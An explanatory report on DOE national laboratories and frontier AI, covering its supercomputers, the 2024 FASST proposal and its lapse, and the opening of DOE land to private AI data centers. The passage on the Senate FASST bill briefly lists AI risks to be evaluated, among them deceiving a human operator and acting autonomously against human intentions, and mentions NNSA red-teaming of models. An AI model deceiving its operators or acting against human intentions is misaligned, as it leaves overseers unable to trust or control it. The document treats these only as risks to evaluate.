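# US national laboratories and frontier AI: FASST, data centers on Energy Department land, and the Genesis Mission

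## The national laboratories and how the largest AI computers moved to private companies

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and energy policy, and for much of its research in the physical sciences. It owns 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. For decades the laboratories have run many of the world's fastest computers, and until about 2023 they also had some of the largest computers suitable for training artificial intelligence (AI). Private companies have since built far bigger ones. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the computing behind them, now runs almost entirely on company-owned machines. Since 2024, DOE has been trying to regain a place in frontier AI.

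### Who controls what inside the Energy Department

DOE owns most of its laboratories' land, buildings and equipment, though a few laboratories stand on land it leases from universities. At 16 of the 17, a contractor employs most of the staff under a management contract with the department. The government itself runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The contractor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. At Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, it is a company owned by the University of Chicago. So when DOE buys a supercomputer for Oak Ridge, the money and the final authority are federal, but the engineers who run it work for the contractor.

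Responsibility for the laboratories is divided among several DOE offices, each of which controls different machines and land. The Office of Science, which funds basic research, has ten laboratories, including Oak Ridge and Argonne. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency within the department that maintains the nuclear weapons, has three: Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. Other offices direct the remaining four.

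The Office of Environmental Management cleans up places where the government made plutonium and enriched uranium for the Cold War, and it leases out some of that land. Its sites include the former uranium plants near Portsmouth, Ohio, and Paducah, Kentucky, neither of which has a national laboratory. A company can therefore build an AI data center on Energy Department land without involving a laboratory's scientists or computers, although people often use "DOE site" and "national laboratory" as if they meant the same thing.

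### Chips, exaflops and megawatts

An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores that can handle almost any task. An accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This makes accelerators well suited to AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and to many scientific simulations. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and repeats the same equations in each one.

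Engineers rate such machines in floating-point operations per second, or flops, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need about four years to do what a one-exaflop machine does in one second. A zettaflop is a thousand exaflops.

These figures mean little without the numerical precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Many simulations need 64 bits, which keep about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps. AI training works with much less precise numbers. Developers commonly use 16 bits, which keep about three digits, and sometimes use 8 bits. A chip can do many more operations per second at low precision than at high precision, so the same machine has several speeds. Comparing one machine's 64-bit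 speed with another's 8-bit speed is a common mistake.

Analysts often compare AI computers that use different chips by expressing their computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.

Electric power is another measure of size. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the average draw of the city of San Diego at about 800 MW. Some published figures cover only the computing equipment (IT power), while others include cooling and other overhead, so two accurate figures for the same site can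 differ considerably.

### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

DOE has three computers that exceed one exaflop at 64-bit precision. The speeds and power figures in the table come from the June 2026 list by TOP500 (2026), a project that ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations in a test called Linpack. The ranks are from November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

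| Machine | Laboratory and DOE office | Accelerators | Measured speed, 64-bit | Theoretical peak, 64-bit | Power | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, California (NNSA) | about 45,000 from AMD | 1.81 exaflops | 2.82 exaflops | 29.7 MW | 2 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Office of Science) | about 38,000 from AMD | 1.35 exaflops | 2.06 exaflops | 24.6 MW | 3 |
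| Aurora | Argonne, Illinois (Office of Science) | about 64,000 from Intel | 1.01 exaflops | 1.98 exaflops | 38.7 MW | 4 |

The measured speeds are well below the theoretical peaks, partly because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Aurora reaches about half of its theoretical speed on this test, and the other two reach about 65 percent. El Capitan held first place until June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, entered the list at 2.2 exaflops.

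Frontier and Aurora are for open science. Researchers at universities, laboratories and companies apply for time on them for projects in fields such as fusion, materials, climate and astrophysics. The government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain the nuclear weapons stockpile, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported, drawing on Reuters. The United States has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and it now uses simulation for much of the work of judging whether aging warheads would still function.

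All this work shares the same computing time. In 2024 Rick Stevens, who headed computing at Argonne, told a DOE advisory committee that building the scientific AI models he had in mind could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science machines, according to AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). DOE would then need more supercomputers to keep any free for other research. The full speed of a laboratory machine is therefore more than DOE could put into AI without taking time from other research.

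### How the lead passed to industry

Second, third and fourth place in the world is a strong position for simulation, but the ranking is a poor guide for AI because it uses Linpack, which requires 64-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two have similar Linpack scores, but Eagle has AI accelerators, which Fugaku lacks, and is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit precision.

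The laboratories did even better on a mixed-precision test, which is closer to AI work. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier took the top three places on it in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025). But TOP500 ranks only the machines whose owners take part. Pilz and colleagues point out that cloud companies have little reason to, since a Linpack run ties up engineers and hardware that could be earning money, and competitors could learn from the result how much computing power a company has. The November 2026 list had just 27 new systems, the fewest ever. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the shortage to AI data centers taking up the new hardware.

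Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset to get around this problem. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to training large models, and had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance when it started up. They measured performance as theoretical peak, the advertised speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. To find candidates, they ran automated web searches covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts, and checked the entries by hand. They also drew on company announcements and TOP500. The dataset has about 500 systems from that period and 225 older ones.

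Their record of the largest known system at each date traces the handover:

| Date | Largest known AI supercomputer | Peak speed, 16-bit | Chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge | 3.5 exaflops | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2021 | OceanLight, China | 6.0 exaflops | 108,000 | not known | not known |
| June 2022 | Frontier, Oak Ridge | 14.4 exaflops | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
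| June 2024 | A Meta training cluster | 24.3 exaflops | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 198 exaflops | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Frontier's theoretical peak is 14.4 exaflops here and 2.06 in the earlier table because the first figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second for 64-bit. Its power figure is higher because it covers the peak needs of the whole facility. Meta overtook Frontier with fewer chips and about the same power by using a newer generation of accelerator. By contrast, Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, took eight times as many chips as Meta's cluster and cost more than ten times as much as Frontier.

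El Capitan, the largest public system that Pilz and colleagues knew of, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance, or roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents. It had reached the top of the TOP500 list only four months earlier.

Across the whole dataset, the share of total AI supercomputer performance owned by companies rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The remainder had mixed ownership. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, but they fell behind the leading company systems, which grew 2.7-fold a year.

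The dataset behind these percentages covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing AI supercomputing capacity, so a single large omission could change the totals. Governments usually announce their machines, while companies often don't disclose theirs, so the missing capacity is probably mostly private and the true shift may well be larger than the measured one. The date when private companies took the lead is less certain than the shift itself, because an undisclosed company cluster could have passed Frontier before Meta's did.

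Money seems to explain most of the change. Pilz and colleagues argue that government supercomputer budgets grew slowly, while companies that trained commercially useful models attracted investment, which they used to buy more chips and train better models. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, also attributes the slow growth of traditional supercomputers much more to budgets than to technology.

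The gap has widened since. In August 2024 the largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked was a Google campus in Nebraska with 80,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, with 760,000. The record has doubled about every seven months, faster than Pilz and colleagues projected from their own data, which pointed to about 500,000 by June 2026. The largest site by computing capacity is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000. It is owned by SpaceXAI, which resulted from SpaceX's purchase of xAI. El Capitan has about 3 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, though the comparison slightly favors the private site because Epoch AI counts a whole campus as one data center, whether or not a network joins its buildings, while El Capitan is a single machine.

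Epoch AI's power figures are inconsistent about which private campus is largest. Its ranking of November 6, 2026 lists Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. Its general page on data centers lists Colossus 2 first with 1,246 MW. By either figure, the largest private campus draws at least 35 times as much power as El Capitan.

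Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Other organizations can rent computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all of theirs, and universities and government agencies can rent it too. But Pilz and colleagues warn that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can cost too much for academic researchers. They also say that governments find it harder to follow what AI can do when the leading machines belong to companies that publish little about them.

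DOE has tried three ways to return to the frontier of AI computing. In 2024 it proposed its own AI program, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), and asked Congress to fund it. It has also opened federal land to companies that would build and own data centers there. Since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, which it describes as uniting its laboratories and the NNSA with industry and universities to apply AI to science, energy and national security.

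## FASST, the 2024 proposal for a government AI program

FASST grew out of several years of planning at the laboratories. In 2020 an advisory committee to DOE's Office of Science recommended a major program in AI for science. Stevens (2024), in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, counted more than 1,300 researchers who had contributed ideas since 2019. FASST's most direct forerunner was Argonne National Laboratory's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), which reported on workshops held in summer 2022. The participants sorted uses of AI into six categories. Most were fairly specific, such as robots that run experiments or fast AI approximations of slow simulations, but one was the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the workshops, and by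 2024 foundation models had become the center of the plan.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed DOE to work with companies and universities on foundation models, and to develop ways of testing whether AI could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order provided no new money.

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST in May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington, asking the audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry." Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that the program would take on problems in which companies would not or could not invest (*DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*). Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of FASST's architects, said AI companies were interested in science but "can't afford to do it," AIP reported.

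### The four pillars

On July 16, 2024, DOE released a roadmap with four "pillars": AI-ready data, computing, models and applications. The announcement, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set no quantities. Most of the known numbers come from a presentation Stevens gave to a DOE advisory committee in late May. He called it a sketch of a plan, so the numbers show what one architect wanted, and DOE had not committed to them.

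Under the data pillar, DOE would turn the output of its particle accelerators, X-ray sources and simulations into training data for AI. Developers split such data into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens within five years. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion. His targets ranged from 3 trillion for computer science to 100 trillion each for fusion, cosmology and several other fields. The comparison with Llama makes the plan look somewhat more impressive than it is, because a simulation can produce almost unlimited numbers, many of which may be of little use for training. Stevens also warned that late data preparation would delay everything else.

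He proposed computers designed for AI and separate from DOE's general supercomputers. His targets are listed below by federal fiscal year, which starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models trained | Applications | Computing, "AI exaflops" | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
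| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Stevens did not specify the numerical precision of an "AI exaflop." He put ten times DOE's existing capacity at 200 AI exaflops, which suggests 16-bit arithmetic, since Frontier's 16-bit peak is 14.4 exaflops. If so, the plan would have greatly expanded DOE's computing capacity but left it behind industry. In fiscal 2028, DOE would have had about as much capacity as xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. The 2030 target would equal roughly a million H100 chips, less than the capacity of Colossus 2 in 2026. Stevens also hoped to get 1,000 exaflops from 100 megawatts, about 15 times as much computing per megawatt as Colossus.

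Under the models pillar, DOE would train one line of foundation models for open science and another, on classified data, for national security. Stevens gave 11 examples of narrower models, on subjects from particle physics to carbon capture. One of them would read the scientific literature and coordinate the others. He expected each model to need around 100 people and the whole program about 2,000 new staff. He listed the 327 people credited with Llama 3 to illustrate the scale of such work.

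The last pillar, applications, meant adapting the models to hundreds or even thousands of tasks, such as finding battery materials, running the electric grid and modernizing nuclear weapons. Stevens advised teams to start at once with openly available models and swap in better ones later. The advice was sensible, but if other people's models were good enough for the early work, DOE would have had to show that its own were worth the cost.

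### What "safe and trustworthy" was to mean

DOE described the models pillar as "safe, secure, and trustworthy." According to Stevens, a trustworthy scientific model would be consistent with the known laws of physics where the task required it, give reproducible results and handle noisy data. It would also explain its reasoning and withhold restricted information even when a user tried to trick it. These were research goals, and his list of open questions included how to compare the behavior of two models and how to assess a model's knowledge of a scientific field.

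The Senate bill for FASST was more concrete. It would have required DOE to run a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, in consultation with the defense, homeland security, commerce and intelligence authorities. DOE would have had to classify at least seven dangerous abilities, including producing classified information, helping to design nuclear weapons or write malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against human intentions. The bill would not have given DOE the power to inspect a company's model or stop its release.

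The NNSA had already begun some of this work under the 2023 executive order by red-teaming models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous behavior. FASST would have created a new risk. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that a model trained on classified data could give a foreign adversary a single target from which to extract that data.

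### What Congress did

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) on July 10, six days before the roadmap came out. The first version would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years and required DOE to set up at least eight AI centers at national laboratories, give each at least $30 million a year, and hire and train at least 500 researchers. According to Utility Dive, Manchin argued that using existing laboratories would be cheaper and faster than starting from scratch.

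Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization act sets up the program and often names the sums that Congress may later provide. An appropriations act, which Congress is supposed to pass every year, then provides the money. An agency cannot spend an authorized sum until Congress appropriates it, so passing the bill would not by itself have provided the $2.4 billion.

It was a large sum for DOE, more than twice the $1.02 billion that its main computing research program received in fiscal 2024. It looks smaller beside private spending, since the five-year total of $12 billion would have bought fewer than two machines like Colossus. Kaushik thought that FASST would need tens of billions over five years.

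Neither chamber's committees came close to the amount Manchin and Murkowski wanted to authorize. The White House had asked for $455 million for AI projects across DOE in fiscal 2025. On August 1, 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee voiced support for FASST and recommended a new $100 million budget line for AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* (2024). That line was about 4 percent of the senators' figure and was part of a plan to spend at least $160 million on AI across the Office of Science.

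House members proposed a different bill in September. It would have authorized $300 million a year through fiscal 2030 for a broad DOE research program and did not mention FASST, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024). The House science committee approved the bill by voice vote (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*).

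The Senate energy committee approved a rewritten version of the Manchin-Murkowski bill on November 19. The U.S. Senate's reported version of the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) kept the eight centers and the 500 researchers but dropped the $2.4 billion and the $30 million guaranteed to each center. It also added a section on screening laboratory visitors from countries such as China and Russia. Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The appropriators' $100 million line item never became law either. In March 2025, Congress funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year mostly at the previous year's levels.

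### The request for information

While the bills were in committee, DOE asked the public how to carry out the plan. Its request for information of September 12, 2024 covered all four pillars, as well as staffing and governance. For example, DOE asked which scientific data it should turn into tokens first and how it could share models openly while protecting national security. Responses were due on November 11. In December, DOE cited "overwhelming public interest" and reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025.

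Several organizations welcomed FASST and asked DOE to address their own concerns. SIIA (2024), the software industry's trade association, ranked it among the government's most significant AI efforts. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, wanted the government to build its own AI expertise and support public infrastructure at every level of the technology, according to its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024). Mozilla (2024) wanted open source to be a priority throughout, from public datasets to red-teaming with outside developers. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) covered model release and safety tests. The two are hard to separate because a model good enough at chemistry to help a laboratory may also help someone make a weapon.

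Glenn Lockwood, a former employee of a DOE laboratory who had moved to the AI infrastructure industry, argued in his response, *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024), that DOE was planning as if it still led the computer industry. In its request, DOE had credited its earlier supercomputer program with helping to develop critical parts of the chips behind leading AI models. Lockwood disagreed, and pointed to Tensor Cores, the circuits in Nvidia's chips that speed up AI arithmetic. They first appeared at scale in Oak Ridge's Summit in 2018, but the press release for Summit's launch did not mention them. A press release is weak evidence of who influenced a chip's design. Lockwood made a stronger argument about buying power, which was that four customers accounted for almost half of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, and each bought more than DOE's computing programs could.

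That weakness affected how DOE could work with industry. DOE was used to being a customer. It paid companies such as HPE and AMD, whose business was serving customers, to build machines and sometimes to adapt their products to its needs. Lockwood argued that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to use their computers and staff for their own products, and that money was their least scarce resource. A low-margin government contract with heavy reporting duties would therefore not attract them, and DOE would have to work out what it could do for them. Lockwood's argument also undercuts Stevens's claim that the companies could not afford science. They could raise the money, but any chips and engineers they gave to DOE would be unavailable for more profitable work.

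DOE was also slow by industry's standards. It asked for bids on Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the TOP500 list in June 2022. Lockwood noted that xAI and Nvidia had gone from installing a cluster's first rack to running its first job in under three weeks, though that excludes planning and construction, so the two timelines are not directly comparable. He wanted DOE to accept less oversight and more failures in exchange for speed. He also wanted scientists to ask what they could achieve with 16-bit arithmetic before insisting on 64-bit machines.

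His most damaging criticism was that DOE had not decided what it meant by a foundation model. Its officials talked about models with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), but then cited successes from scientific models with a few billion. The Senate bill had the same problem because it defined a foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters, which would have excluded many of the scientific models Lockwood had in mind.

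Large models and small specialized ones call for very different programs. Lockwood estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, would have occupied all of Frontier for at least three to six months. Companies were already training such models at scales DOE could not match. He recommended that DOE use industry's best models to generate training data, combine it with the laboratories' own data and expertise, and train small specialized models on its own machines.

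Lockwood's new employer was in the industry he wanted DOE to follow, and he acknowledged that parts of his response might sound like "corporate shilling." But most of his argument rests on purchasing figures and dates that do not depend on his loyalties. DOE does not appear to have published a reply. The request did not require one, and the administration that issued it had been out of office for four weeks when the extended comment period closed.

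### How FASST lapsed and what survived

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Congress had neither authorized FASST nor given it its own appropriation, so the new administration could let it lapse without asking Congress. The Senate bill that would have given FASST and Fu's office a legal basis had died weeks earlier. The change of administration ended FASST, but lack of money had already stalled it. In November 2024, Lockwood said he could not give a schedule for the program because it had no funding. He later said that the Genesis Mission had replaced it.

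Much of the plan returned under the name Genesis Mission. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, Stevens describes Argonne's part in Genesis and compares its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. A July 2025 law revived the data pillar. Citing that law, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) proposed a consortium with private partners to prepare the laboratories' scientific data. DOE issued it on November 13, less than two weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order. In December, DOE announced $320 million for AI projects, including $30 million for Argonne's work on AI models, according to AIP's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025).

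The American Science Cloud, the shared service through which Genesis users reach data, models and computing, also builds on an earlier program, the Integrated Research Infrastructure, according to slides from the Department of Energy (2026). That program is intended to link the laboratories' instruments and computers, and Stevens had included it in his diagram of FASST.

FASST accounts for only part of this continuity. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds that the 26 scientific challenges DOE set for Genesis come largely from existing laboratory projects. The laboratories would probably have pursued many of them whatever the program was called. DOE's approach to industry has changed more. Its 2026 slides describe "novel public-private partnerships" as a way to add computing at the laboratories, which is closer to what Lockwood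 had urged than an ordinary supercomputer purchase would be.

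## How Energy Department land was opened to private AI data centers

Unlike FASST, which needed money from Congress, leasing land to private developers required very little from lawmakers. The tenants would pay for construction, and Congress had given DOE the power to lease its property decades earlier. In 2025, two presidents tried to use that power to put AI data centers on federal land. They acted within about six months of each other but set very different requirements for tenants.

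### Executive Order 14141 and its conditions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It required the secretaries of energy and defense each to find, if possible, at least three suitable sites for "frontier AI data centers" by February 28. The order defined these as data centers able to train a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art, either in performance or in the computing used to develop it. The definition set no fixed size, so the threshold would have risen as companies built larger machines.

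The secretaries were to favor land near high-voltage lines with spare capacity, away from protected waters and outside areas with persistent air pollution. They then had to open a competition by March 31, close it within 30 days and name the winners by June 30. The winners would aim to start building by January 1, 2026 and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

The electricity condition was probably the hardest to meet. The order would have required enough new clean generation to match a data center's use hour by hour, from plants that could deliver power to it. This was stricter than the annual matching companies often rely on, in which they claim to run on clean power because they buy as much of it over a year as they use, even if their data centers draw on gas plants at night. "Clean" covered renewables, nuclear plants, and fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90 percent of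 their carbon dioxide. But a new reactor usually takes much longer than three years to build, so the condition was hard to reconcile with the 2027 target.

Tenants would also have had to follow federal standards for physical, cyber and supply-chain security. The standards covered model weights (a trained model's parameters), because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The order also required data-center owners or operators to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreement was to allow joint research and evaluations of national-security and other significant risks. It would have covered any model developed, stored or run at the site, including models trained elsewhere. AI companies' agreements with the institute were otherwise voluntary, but the lease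 would have made this one mandatory. But the clause set no standard that a model had to meet and gave the institute no power to stop a release.

The secretaries had to impose these terms only where the law allowed and where they judged that the terms served defense, security or the public interest. The order therefore instructed DOE's negotiators but left them room to soften the terms. Its effect on a signed lease is unknown because it lapsed before DOE had chosen any tenants.

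### The list of 16 sites

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day but left this one in force for six months. On April 3, 2025, DOE named 16 possible sites and gave the public 30 days to respond to a formal request for information. In the trade press, Capacity Media's *DOE identifies 16 federal sites for fast-tracked data centre construction* described this as following through on Biden's order, while DOE presented it as carrying out Trump's own AI order of January 23. In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (Department of Energy, 2025), DOE aimed for construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. Biden's targets were almost exactly the same, which suggests that Capacity Media was at least partly right.

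The terms DOE outlined already left out the earlier conditions on clean power and model evaluation. DOE wrote that leases could require tenants to pay for construction, operation and any grid upgrades they needed. It asked developers which energy sources they wanted, and its questions covered fossil-fuel plants as well as reactors and geothermal wells. It also asked whether tenants might share computing with researchers, and which DOE scientific data they would like for training.

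Eleven of the 16 sites were national laboratories:

- Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics, which belong to the Office of Science
- Los Alamos and Sandia, which belong to the NNSA
- Idaho, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which other DOE offices direct

The other five were the former uranium plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, the Pantex and Kansas City weapons plants, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for weapons. Savannah River contains a national laboratory, but the laboratory occupies a small part of a large industrial reservation.

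In *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (Department of Energy, 2025), DOE promoted the sites as having energy infrastructure in place, offering quick permits for new power generation such as nuclear, and putting companies beside its researchers. Few of the 16 had all of these advantages. Portsmouth, for instance, had a history of heavy electricity use but no laboratory.

### The July 2025 order

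On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It revoked Biden's order without setting comparable conditions for tenants, and dealt mainly with how quickly projects could get permits and financial support. A project could qualify if it added more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, had at least $500 million in committed investment, or protected national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designated it. The order also told DOE and the Interior Department to offer sites after consulting industry.

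The Energy Department's invitations to developers brought back some of the old conditions in weaker form. The fullest example is the one for Paducah, *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*, which included ownership rules and a review of foreign connections.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025, and DOE's later invitations |
|---|---|---|
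| Electricity | New clean supply, matched hour by hour | No clean-power requirement; DOE preferred nuclear and geothermal |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement in the order |
| Security | Federal standards, including for model weights | No standards in the order; Paducah bidders had to submit security plans |
| Investors | Disclosure, with limits on investors who posed a security risk | No rule in the order; Paducah required majority US ownership and a foreign-influence review |
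| Government access to models | Access for national-security uses, at market rates or better | No requirement in the order |
| Computing for small firms | A plan to offer them spare capacity | No requirement in the order |
| Advanced chips | A share made in the United States, or a plan to qualify such chips | No requirement in the order |
| Costs | Tenant pays, including market rent and decommissioning | Tenant pays to build, operate and decommission |

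REGlobal's *Federal action to fuel data center boom* describes the July order as removing requirements on diversity, equity, inclusion and climate. That description covers the clean-power rule but omits the requirements to evaluate models and protect their weights, which lapsed at the same time and had little to do with diversity or climate.

### Four sites and the offices in charge of them

The day after Trump signed the order, DOE chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, Paducah and Savannah River. Its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (Department of Energy, 2025), gave only general reasons, such as the sites' suitability for large data centers and new power plants. DOE said it was still evaluating other sites. Portsmouth was not among the first four, but it later became the planned site of a 10-gigawatt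 campus with OpenAI as tenant.

The April list named Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but in July DOE chose the whole Oak Ridge Reservation, the larger federal property around it. That let DOE offer land at a former uranium plant, now called the East Tennessee Technology Park, as well as land near the laboratory. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) calls the land in all four invitations "DOE laboratory lands," which is wrong for Paducah and misleading for much of the rest.

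Several DOE offices ran the competition. In *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, Akers (2025) told a National Academies audience that each invitation came from the office responsible for the land, and that Oak Ridge had two.

| Site | DOE office | Opened | Proposals due | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Idaho Operations Office, for the Office of Nuclear Energy | September 8, 2025 | November 7, 2025 | About 100,000 acres, with 44,000 prioritized |
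| Oak Ridge | Office of Science, near the laboratory; Office of Environmental Management, at the former plant | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | About 95 and 150 acres |
| Savannah River | NNSA | September 30, 2025 | December 5, 2025 | 3,103 acres in ten tracts, with 250 to 450 to be leased |
| Paducah | Office of Environmental Management | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | About 785 acres |

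DOE's main legal authority is section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gives it broad power to acquire, lease and dispose of property. Depending on the length and terms of the arrangement, DOE can grant a lease or an easement, which is a right to use land for a stated purpose.

DOE can also lease land at former production sites under a second law, the Hall Amendment of 1993, which covers property it does not currently need at facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. The statute's text on govinfo limits these leases to ten years but allows an option to renew for longer if the secretary meets certain conditions. The option matters because lenders might not finance a power plant on a ten-year lease. The Environmental Protection Agency must also agree that the lease protects health and the environment, according to EPA's *Joint Policy for Leasing of Real Property at DOE Sites*.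 Both laws apply at Paducah, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*.

### From invitation to operating data center

DOE called its invitation to developers a request for applications in Idaho, a request for proposals at Oak Ridge and Savannah River, and a request for offers at Paducah, but the procedure was much the same at all four sites. DOE would collect rent for the land and would not buy computing. Developers could propose a data center with its own power supply, a data center with new power generation added later, or an energy project alone.

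Bidders usually needed partners, since few companies can finance a campus, build power plants and find users for the computers. DOE judged proposals on technical readiness, finances and plans for obtaining permits, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). At Oak Ridge, DOE gave priority to the return to the government and the bidder's financial capability and ranked the project itself lower, while at Paducah it gave equal weight to the chance of success, experience, financing, and regulatory compliance and siting. None of these criteria concerned the models that tenants would train or run, although Biden's order would have required applicants to describe their planned training.

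A winning bidder got only the right to negotiate a lease. DOE had already used this approach in Idaho in a 2024 program for clean energy on former nuclear land, when it selected two solar developers "to enter into lease negotiations" (Department of Energy, *Cleanup to Clean Energy Idaho National Laboratory Site*). For an AI lease, DOE and the developer have to agree on the rent, the length of the lease, liability for old contamination, and who will restore the land at the end. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Idaho DOE wanted rent mainly in cash, though bidders could offer payment in kind.

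Environmental review comes before construction. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major actions, which can take years if the effects are significant. The quickest route is a categorical exclusion, which covers types of action that normally have no significant effect and so need no detailed study. The July order directed agencies to create more of these exclusions for data centers, and DOE officials said they would apply them liberally in Idaho, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*.

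A campus drawing hundreds of megawatts, perhaps with a reactor beside it, does not obviously fit that description, and opponents could challenge an exclusion in court. The July order also creates a presumption that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger review. But that rule concerns financial aid, and a lease of federal land is a separate decision. Other laws on historic sites, endangered species and contaminated land still apply.

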